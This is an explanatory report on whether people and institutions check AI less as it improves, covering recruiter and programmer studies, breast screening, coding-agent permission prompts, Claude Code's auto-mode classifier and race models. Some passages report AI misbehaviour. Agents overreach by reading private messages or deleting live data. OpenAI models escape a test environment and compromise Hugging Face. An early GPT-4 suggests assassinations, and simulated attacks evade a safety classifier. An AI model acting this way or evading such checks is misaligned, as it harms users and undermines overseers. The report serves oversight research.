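A person reading an AI's answer has more time to think than a driver on a highway, but must also decide how closely to watch a system that is usually right. In its 2023 *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report published with that model, OpenAI warned that hallucinations (false statements by an AI model) "can become more dangerous as models become more truthful", because people might watch less closely. People try a model on subjects they know, find that it is right, and then trust it on subjects they don't know.

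OpenAI expected overreliance to grow for two more reasons. Mistakes would become harder for the average user to notice, and people who depended on the model might lose skills or never acquire them. Of these three reasons, only growing trust fits the definition of risk compensation. When mistakes are harder to notice, people catch a smaller share of them even if they look just as closely.

Even if each mistake becomes more dangerous, as OpenAI warned, total harm can still fall. When the staff in the earlier example relaxed from catching 80% of mistakes to 70%, each mistake became 50% more likely to reach a customer, but fewer wrong replies went out than before the upgrade. OpenAI gave no figures for how much less people would check, so we can't tell from its warning whether the whole gain from better AI would be lost.

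### A model of when to look

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua modelled a recruiter who gets an AI assessment of each job candidate. The recruiter can examine the application, which takes effort but always gives the right answer, or rely on the AI's assessment, which is a strong signal for some candidates and a weak one for others.

Let C be the effort of examining an application, on a scale where the harm from a wrong decision is 1. After seeing the AI's signal, the recruiter estimates the chance that the candidate is good enough. If this chance lies between C and 1 − C, the recruiter examines the application. Otherwise the AI is so likely to be right that examining the application isn't worth the effort.

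A more precise AI gives strong signals more often, so the recruiter examines fewer applications. The AI is also wrong less often about the ones the recruiter skips, so the total number of mistakes can go up or down. The table shows the model's results for C = 0.1 when half the candidates are good enough.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Applications examined | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 100% | 0% |
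| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 16% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 3% | 0.2% |

Mistakes rise and then fall as the AI improves, the same pattern as in Trammell's model of a developer with a limit on useful risk. When the AI improves from 75% to 85%, the offset share is above 100%. The recruiter is still better off, because the combined loss from effort and mistakes falls from 0.09 to about 0.065 per application, but an employer who cares only about hiring the right people is worse off.

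The zero in the first row depends on the assumption that a recruiter who makes an effort is always right. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that real recruiters make mistakes even when they try, so a good enough AI would leave them more accurate than they were without one. The same assumption explains his result that people who underrate the AI make better decisions, because they examine more applications and in the model this never does harm.

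### What the recruiters did

Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters through an online platform. Each judged 44 applicants for a software engineering job on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew which judgments were right. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback, then judged the other 32 without feedback. The results below leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figure for each AI is the average for recruiters without AI plus that AI's estimated effect. The score out of ten also reflects how confident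 the recruiters were in each decision.

| AI | Correct decisions | Score out of ten | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Almost perfect | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the weaker of the two imperfect AIs spent about 11 seconds longer on each application, which is the clearest difference between the groups. There is much less evidence that they were also more accurate. Their one-point lead in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52), and their lead in the score out of ten is borderline (p = 0.06). The data are consistent with the better AI making recruiters anywhere from about two points more accurate to four points less accurate. Even a two-point gain would be small, given that the better AI was itself ten points more accurate.

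But "falling asleep" describes the time figures better than the accuracy figures, because inattention can't fully explain the recruiters' low accuracy. A recruiter who blindly followed the better AI would have been right about 85% of the time, but these recruiters managed only 74% because they overruled the AI when it was right. Recruiters with an almost perfect AI did the same, and managed 85% instead of nearly 100%.

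Recruiters with the better AI worked about as long as recruiters with none, so the time figures could mean that the weaker AI made people work harder, perhaps to check its doubtful advice, rather than that the better AI made them work less. Also, nobody's AI improved during the experiment. To observe risk compensation directly, a researcher would need to upgrade the AI and watch how the same people responded.

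The AI's effect on accuracy seemed to depend on the recruiters' experience. About 72% said they had considerable experience in hiring. The weaker AI raised this group's accuracy by 3.1 points and the better one by 1.0. The less experienced recruiters gained 0.4 points with the weaker AI and 2.5 with the better one. Experienced recruiters also gained less from the almost perfect AI. Dell'Acqua concludes that they were more inclined to think for themselves, which helps when the AI is often wrong and hurts when it is right. However, the less experienced group had only 49 people across all four conditions, so its figures are very uncertain.

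The experiment predates current AI models. Its two imperfect AIs were prediction programs that software engineers had written for an earlier study. A chatbot, by contrast, can explain its answer at length, which might help a recruiter spot a mistake or might make the mistake more convincing.

Later experiments have not repeated this design, but some of their results point the other way. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) tested how people's concern for their image affects their use of AI. Participants overruled advice that they knew was 85% accurate, though their own answers were right only about 25% of the time. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who reviewed court cases with an AI assistant that supplied citations were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 24% to 34% less time than those without it. Neither experiment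 shows how people respond when an AI improves, but the second suggests that people who spend less time may still be checking well.

### Missing more without trying less

People may also catch a smaller share of mistakes simply because mistakes have become rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people searched images for a target and missed a larger share of targets when fewer images contained one. In one experiment, when only 10% of the images had a target, people missed more than half of the targets. Taking a majority vote of several people did not help, because the vote is wrong whenever most of them miss the target.

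These people were not looking for an AI's mistakes, so this is only an analogy. If the same thing happens with AI-written replies, the firm's staff would catch a smaller share of mistakes after the upgrade even if they read every draft as carefully as before. A manager might then wrongly accuse them of slacking, and a second reviewer might help less than expected.

As AI improves, people may also see fewer signs that it can be wrong. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two studies in which people judged an AI less accurate after it failed at an easy task than after it failed at a hard one. If a new model stops failing at easy tasks but still fails at hard ones, its users no longer see the failures most likely to make them cautious.

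### Programmers who were sure they had checked

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its work without evaluating it carefully. The users said they checked less when the stakes were low, when time was short and when they were confident in the AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some had knowingly decided to save the effort, as in risk compensation, while others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking, which is closer to complacency. One said they started checking again after finding a citation to an article that didn't exist.

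The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible test, and in two it passed the test but contained a hidden defect. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the test covered only basic functions.

The participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at four or five out of five 79% of the time. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did at least one check beyond the required test, but often it was the wrong check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In five tasks they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't recognise it. A firm that used how often its staff checked to judge how many mistakes they caught would therefore overestimate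 the number.

A visible failure did not make people more careful for long, if at all. They fixed about 39% of hidden defects in tasks before the failure and 40% in tasks after it. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. This suggests that people relaxed again after a single success, but the 1-in-11 figure comes from just six people.

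Showing participants their results seems to have helped more. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. They didn't check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

Every participant used the same agent, so the experiment can't show whether people would check a better one less. The evidence that they would comes from the interviews. One participant also said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve more effort, so these programmers might have been more careful with code they had to keep using.

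### When less checking makes sense

Checking less can be the right response to a better tool. Suppose a firm spends $1 of staff time reading each AI-written reply and loses $15 for each wrong reply it sends. With the old tool, 10% of replies contain a mistake and staff catch 80% of those, so reading a reply saves $1.20 on average. After the upgrade, reading a reply saves only 60 cents, less than the $1 it costs.

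If the staff stop reading, 50 wrong replies go out each month instead of 20. The offset share is 400%, yet the firm's total cost falls from $1,300 to $750. But if each wrong reply also costs the customer $20, reading a draft saves the firm and the customer $1.40 in total, so the staff should keep reading.

This calculation uses an average error rate, but some drafts are much more likely to be wrong than others. A firm can save time with less harm if it knows which drafts to check. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters were more accurate than an AI fact-checker on the statements where the AI was less confident. People could concentrate on those statements and leave more of the rest to the AI, but they would then miss mistakes the AI made confidently.

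### Better screening with less reading

A Swedish breast screening trial called MASAI tested selective checking. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned half of about 106,000 women to screening in which an AI system helped decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram.

In the trial reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. The rest were diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women who did not have cancer. Most of the improvement came from 76 extra cancers found at screening. Only about 11 fewer women had a cancer diagnosed later, a difference that could be chance. The trial therefore shows that AI helped radiologists find more cancers, but not yet that it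 prevented many dangerous misses.

The radiologists achieved this with 44% fewer readings. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one read the rest. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, covers the first 80,000 women. In the AI group, one in 14 examinations with a score of 10 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in 5,000 of those with a score from 1 to 7. The second readings that the hospital dropped were therefore mostly of examinations unlikely to show cancer.

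This workflow may have limited compensation because radiologists read each image and had to form their own view before they turned on the AI's marks. But they could see the risk score from the start. The researchers chose this deliberately, hoping that radiologists would look harder at high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones.

The radiologists also kept the final decision and often disagreed with the AI. The trial's instructions told them to call back women in the riskiest 1% or so unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they called back only 39%. This shows that they didn't simply obey high scores, but it is weaker evidence about low scores, where an inattentive radiologist could pass an image without anyone noticing for a year or two. For this reason, the researchers watched for a fall in the share of women called back, which could have meant that radiologists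 were missing cancers.

The trial didn't test these features separately, so their individual effects are unknown. It also compared AI with no AI, so its results already include any drop in the radiologists' attention. The offset share for cancers found at screening was therefore below 100%, but nobody knows how many more the radiologists would have found if they had stayed as attentive as before.

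Less rigorous comparisons in other countries have found similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 screenings in Germany, and from 7.0 to 8.2 in Denmark, where radiologists also did a third less reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which radiologists did their first reading without seeing the AI's opinion. The AI could then send an examination to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Radiologists might still relax during the first reading if they knew the AI was there as a backup.

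### Less effort or less skill?

MASAI enrolled women over 20 months, so it can show better than a one-hour experiment whether people relax over time. AI raised the number of cancers found by 20% among the first 80,000 women and by 29% in the whole trial. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, suggest that the radiologists were learning to use the AI and perhaps trusting it more. The increase may also be chance, since screening found only 94 cancers with AI and 59 without among the women enrolled after the first 80,000.

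Almost none of the radiologists learned the first results until enrolment had ended. Like participants in the early PrEP trials, they were using protection before anyone had told them it worked. Lång and colleagues warned that good results could lead to overreliance later, so the trial may have missed the period when risk compensation was most likely.

Radiologists who had lost skill, rather than just made less effort when they had AI, would do worse without it. The trial provides a rough test of this, because the same 16 radiologists read mammograms both with and without AI, rolling a die before each session to decide which. Without AI, they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, in line with the rate of 5 that the researchers had expected from the existing programme. This gives no sign that they were losing their ability to read mammograms unaided.

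However, the die also kept the radiologists in practice by assigning them some sessions without AI. A clinic that used AI for every examination would not give its radiologists that practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that organisations deliberately preserve their staff's skills and rotate people through oversight work to protect their attention. Regular sessions without AI could help preserve those skills, but would give up some of the time AI saves.

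In the programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues found that advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, but that the less experienced were no less confident. How often participants used AI agents made no clear difference. There were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, so these figures are rough and can't show whether using AI had weakened anyone's skills. One interviewee, however, said their coding was getting rusty because they generated everything with AI.

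## How do users of coding agents change with experience?

Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well programmers check code that an agent has written. But a coding agent also acts on the user's computer while it works, and the user must decide how closely to watch those actions. To fix a broken login page, for example, it reads the relevant files, edits the code, runs tests and tries again if they fail. In Claude Code, one instruction sets off about ten actions on average and sometimes over 100, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but left the agent about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

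Before some actions, the agent stops and shows a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse a particular command, file change or use of an outside service. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let the Agent Do It?* that the user has to judge both what the action would do and whether it fits the task.

These prompts matter because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that those who are careful about code aren't necessarily careful about actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest. So c, the share of errors that people catch, can stay high for mistakes in the code while it falls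 for harmful actions.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

The largest study of how users change is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.)

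These figures could mean that oversight weakens with experience, because users who turn on auto-approve no longer see each action before it happens. Anthropic prefers the explanation that users change how they oversee the agent. They rarely need to interrupt while they are approving every step, but once they let the agent work on its own, they interrupt when it goes wrong.

Interruptions can replace approvals only if they stop the same harmful actions, but most seem to happen for other reasons. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% said they did so when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The rise in interruptions shows that many experienced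 users are still paying attention, but not that they would stop a dangerous command in time.

The study also compares newer users with those who kept using Claude Code. Its auto-approve figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so new users who changed that setting could only make it ask less often. The models also improved over the period, so the figures don't show whether users were responding to better models or to growing familiarity with the agent.

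The longest turns, which nearly doubled in length over three months, are just as hard to interpret. They make up about one turn in a thousand, and the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as many new users arrived. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less looks like a sensible response to a better tool, though a success rate doesn't measure accidental damage.

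Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. The vast majority were low-risk, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But people were less involved in complex work, playing some part in 67% of actions on highly complex tasks compared with 87% on the simplest ones. Claude made these estimates and tended to overstate human involvement.

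### What developers say about their own care

If experienced users had only changed their method, those who gave agents more freedom might take other precautions. Wu and colleagues found "no sign of such compensation". Compensation here means taking extra care to make up for extra freedom, which is the opposite of risk compensation. In 48 of 77 comparisons, developers who gave agents more autonomy were also more likely to approve actions without close review. They were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could access. This counts against the idea that users only change their method, but the survey compared different developers at one time and relied on their own accounts.

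Knowing of a security or privacy problem involving agents didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of one, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps developers who approve actions freely run into more problems.

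Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners about permission requests. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate, and 21% approved requests by default. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". But 77% looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 69% interrupted or redirected agents when necessary. Many practitioners seem to save their attention for requests they consider dangerous, which could work well if they can recognise which requests are dangerous.

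### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests (proposed code changes) in public software projects, so it could track changes in the same person's behavior, which a one-time survey can't do. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

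Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains this, but agents were improving during the same months, and better code deserves more approvals and fewer comments. The researchers reply that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. However, each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Reviewers have also been commenting less on code with no sign of AI use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that by June 2026, comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46% for other pull requests. Growing trust in agents can't easily explain the second decline unless much of that code came from undetected AI use, but a general shortage of reviewing time could explain both.

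### How many dangerous commands do people catch?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed before starting work. The company thinks many users were approving prompts by reflex. The approval rate can't prove this, because attentive users would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly every action were safe. The higher rejection rate for plans doesn't prove it either, because people may reject a safe plan when they want something different.

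An experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

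This fall looks like automation complacency, or what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". It is not risk compensation, because nothing became safer during the session. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is also between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

The setting was artificial too. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own work.

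People did much better in a different experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. One group had to approve or refuse each of the agent's 18 actions, and refused about 60% of the seven that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. The prompts described each action in plain language, and over a third of the actions deserved a refusal, whereas the coding testers saw one dangerous command among many safe ones. The command may have been easier to miss because it was rare, as in the image-search experiments.

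Developers often get much less help from the approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had turned on auto-approve in 80 of these, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often auto-approve leads to trouble.

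Another group in Yan's study first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they chose whether the agent should go ahead, ask first or never do it. They then blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Most had chosen "ask first", and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the agent asked about. This could be risk compensation if setting the rules made people feel protected. But they didn't report feeling more in control than the other groups, so the reason is unclear.

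### An automated check replaces the prompts

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, called auto mode, in new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. A separate AI classifier examines each action and blocks any it flags as destructive, irreversible or outside the user's working environment. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. In October, Anthropic announced auto mode as the default for most of its other Claude apps.

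The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment (89.0%). The testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so having people also review every action the check allowed would have raised the total caught to 89.6%. This supports Anthropic's view that replacing the prompts loses little protection, at least when people are as inattentive as these testers.

Yan found no sign that people read prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them. In a third group, a model let some actions through, so participants saw prompts for only ten of the 18, including all seven that overreached. They refused those seven 54% of the time, slightly less often than the group that saw every prompt, though the gap is small enough to be chance. People might still respond differently to a coding agent that prompted them once a day instead of a hundred times.

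Auto mode is a useful test case for risk compensation because Anthropic promoted this safety measure as a way to use the agent more. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, said it would let users "run longer tasks with fewer interruptions". Among business customers, people who used it shipped about 25% more pull requests. One customer, Nuro, runs research agents overnight and has their work ready for review in the morning. In the earlier formula, N rises while people stop checking most individual actions. But adopters chose auto mode themselves and may already have been the most productive users, so the 25% isn't a reliable estimate of its effect.

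Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code. Outside firms did some of the testing. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran simulated attacks against the check, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen it. The share of attacks the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed these attacks to be difficult, so these rates don't show how often the check fails in ordinary use.

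### How much extra use would cancel the gain?

Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% under auto mode.

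Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged sessions equally often in both modes, their ratio (6.3 / 2.4) suggests that people could run about 2.6 times as many sessions before total harm returned to its old level. Anthropic doesn't report the flagging rates.

If it flagged 1% of manual sessions, 10,000 sessions would include 100 flagged ones, of which 6.3 would contain serious harm. The table shows what would follow from different flagging rates under auto mode.

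| Auto mode sessions flagged | Harmful sessions per 10,000 | Growth in sessions that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.2 | 5.3 times as many |
| 1% | 2.4 | 2.6 times as many |
| 2% | 4.8 | 1.3 times as many |
| 3% | 7.2 | None: harm has already risen |

The flagging rate could be higher or lower in auto mode. Auto mode sessions may be longer, which gives the agent more chances to do something suspicious. If the system also flagged sessions for actions that the check then blocked, these would add harmless cases and lower the 2.4%. But if the check made dangerous behaviour rarer, the system would flag fewer sessions.

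The offset share is just as sensitive to assumptions. If sessions grew by 25%, in line with the pull requests, and the flagging rates were equal, harmful sessions would rise from 2.4 to 3.0 for every 6.3 under manual approval, and the offset share would be about 15%. If the flagging rate also doubled because users gave the agent longer and riskier tasks, harmful sessions would rise to 6.0 and the offset share to about 92%.

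The comparison would be unfair even if flagging rates were equal, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. If users followed similar advice in May and June, the manual sessions included more dangerous work, which makes auto mode look safer than it is. If bolder users chose auto mode, it looks more dangerous than it is. A trial that assigned the mode at random would remove much of this uncertainty, and counting serious harm per user would also capture the effect of any growth in use.

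### More valuable work and twice the output

People have also begun to use coding agents for different work. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, such as deploying or configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. The estimated value of the average session, based on what freelancers charge for similar work, rose by 27%.

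This suggests that L, the loss from each error, may be rising, since a mistake in a running system can affect customers immediately. However, a valuable task isn't necessarily a dangerous one, and the mix of users may have changed over those months. People who knew more about the subject also delegated more. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice, and experts' sessions succeeded more often. Delegating more can therefore reflect skill as well as carelessness.

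The best evidence on what happens as output grows comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied records from 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that each developer's own use of AI multiplied output by about 1.5. They couldn't tell how much of the remaining growth also came from AI.

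The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. In the researchers' model, though, reverts per developer grew about 1.4 times while pull requests grew 1.8 times. If every revert represented the same amount of harm, total harm rose even though each change was slightly less likely to be reverted. The offset share would then be above 100%, but mainly because developers did more work, as the company wanted.

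The share of pull requests reviewed by a person also fell, from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The number of pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. This fits Naito's account of scarce review time better than the explanation that people chose to take more risk because the code had become safer.

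He and colleagues see no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but reverts miss many defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. Reviewers who look at less code may also find fewer changes that need undoing. The company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest, so other firms may get less extra output from the same loss of human review.

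## Do AI companies and the institutions that use AI trade safety gains for riskier uses?

A person who trusts an AI tool more can skim its work, while an institution can change the rules for everyone. A developer can release a stronger model, an employer can drop a second reviewer, and a government can relax a law. These decisions leave dated records, so they are easier to find than a user's lapse of attention. But institutions usually have several reasons for a decision, so it is hard to tell whether a safety gain was one of them.

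Much of the growth in AI use comes from models becoming cheaper and more useful, and would happen even if they were no safer. Risk compensation occurs only if the safety gain itself leads people or institutions to take more risk.

| Institution | What it might do | Other explanations | What would point to compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Release a stronger model | The model was ready and would have come out anyway | It held the model back as unsafe, then released it because a safeguard improved |
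| Organisation using AI | Cut human review, or move AI to higher-stakes work | It was short of reviewers or wanted more output | It cut review after error rates fell, and similar organisations without the improvement did not |
| Government | Relax or postpone rules | Companies lobbied, or it feared falling behind other countries | Officials gave falling harm as their reason, and governments that saw no such fall kept their rules |

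Evidence of this kind would show that an institution compensates, but not by how much.

### Safe enough for the company, too risky for everyone else

Work that makes an AI system safer can lead a company to release it too early. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) call this the "dangerous valley" problem in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. A company won't release a system so dangerous that it would probably ruin the company. It will release a very safe one, which poses little accident risk to the public. A system between these extremes can have a risk that is acceptable to the company but too high for society, because other people bear most of the harm.

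Suppose a release would earn a company $10 billion and bring other people benefits worth $20 billion. A catastrophe would cost the company $50 billion, which is everything it owns, and cost other people $1,450 billion. The company gains on average if the chance of catastrophe is below 20% (10 ÷ 50), but society as a whole gains only if the chance is below 2% (30 ÷ 1,500).

If safety work cuts the chance from 30% to 10%, the company goes ahead, and society loses $120 billion on average. If the work cuts it to 1%, society gains $15 billion. Guest and colleagues add that the valley can also appear before release, when a company decides whether to start or continue training a system that could do harm during development.

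Training on human feedback makes models more reliable, and Trammell suggested that this may already have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable, and so perhaps more dangerous, models. In this safety technique, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the ones they rated highly.

An early version of GPT-4 gives the idea some support. Guest and colleagues quote a tester who used it after OpenAI had trained it to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. When the tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in AI and named them. Nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to release that version, so the harmlessness training was probably a condition of release.

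That still doesn't show the training increased harm. The training also made the models more useful, which gave companies a reason to release them whatever the risk. To estimate the offset, we would need to know which models OpenAI would have released without the training.

### How a rival changes the decision

A developer that waits for better safeguards may lose to one that doesn't. The draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states racing to deploy a new technology, such as an AI weapon. In each round, a state can wait, deploy a less powerful version that it understands well (if it has one), or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version offers the best chance of winning but carries the highest risk of a disaster, which would hurt both sides. A state that waits long enough will master the technology and can then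 use it without danger, but its rival may get there first.

In one of their examples, a disaster costs each state 1 and losing the race costs 0.3. One state starts ahead. Each attempt with a well-understood version carries a 5% risk of disaster. Stafford and colleagues find that the states change their behaviour when the risk from the most powerful version crosses about 20% and again at about 17%. The model's rules then give these chances that the race ends in disaster:

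| Risk per attempt, most powerful version | What the states do | Chance the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait, then use the safer version if the laggard catches up | 4% |
| 19% | The leader uses the safer version and the laggard waits, but both use the most powerful version if the laggard catches up | 10% |
| 16% | Both use their most powerful version at once | 17% |
| 10% | The same | 11% |
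| 5% | The same | 5% |

Reducing the risk per attempt from 25% to 16% roughly quadruples the chance of disaster, because both states stop waiting. Further reductions lower that chance, since the states are already taking the largest risk available to them. These figures are for the best case, because Stafford and colleagues use the least dangerous outcome where the model allows several stable ones.

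In this model, rivalry is the only reason to take any risk, whereas Trammell's lone developer takes risks because it values what the technology can do. If losing carried no penalty, both states would wait until they had mastered the technology, and there would be no disaster.

Fiercer rivalry makes the race more dangerous, but it also makes safety work more likely to help. States that are desperate to win were already using the most powerful versions of their AI, so making those versions safer can't make them much bolder. A lagging state with no real chance of winning takes fewer risks, whereas a capable one that badly wants to win neglects safety, and may become more careful if it catches up. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) uses a related model and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly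 improves the chance of victory.

These models describe states, and their numbers are only illustrative. The contest may be milder for companies, since the runner-up can still have plenty of customers. But GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, an interactive version of a similar model, applies the same reasoning to companies. In its example, researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems safer and tell every company about it, yet several years later the systems on the market are as risky as before.

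A company that refuses to take a risk can also lose business to a competitor. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes how the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, while saying it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns. No safety improvement prompted this change, so it is evidence of competitive pressure rather than risk compensation.

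### Are developers holding back?

Developers can respond to safety gains by taking more risks only if safety concerns were holding them back, and in 2024 Trammell saw little sign of that. Developers now show much more restraint. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed certain larger training runs for longer.

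In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that by November both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Six days later, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In August, Anthropic had said that no such pause was necessary.

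Some of this restraint may not be voluntary. The Information reported that OpenAI would first give its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners, and described such limited releases as a "new normal" after the Trump administration's showdown with Anthropic. Companies also aren't holding back every model they don't release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them.

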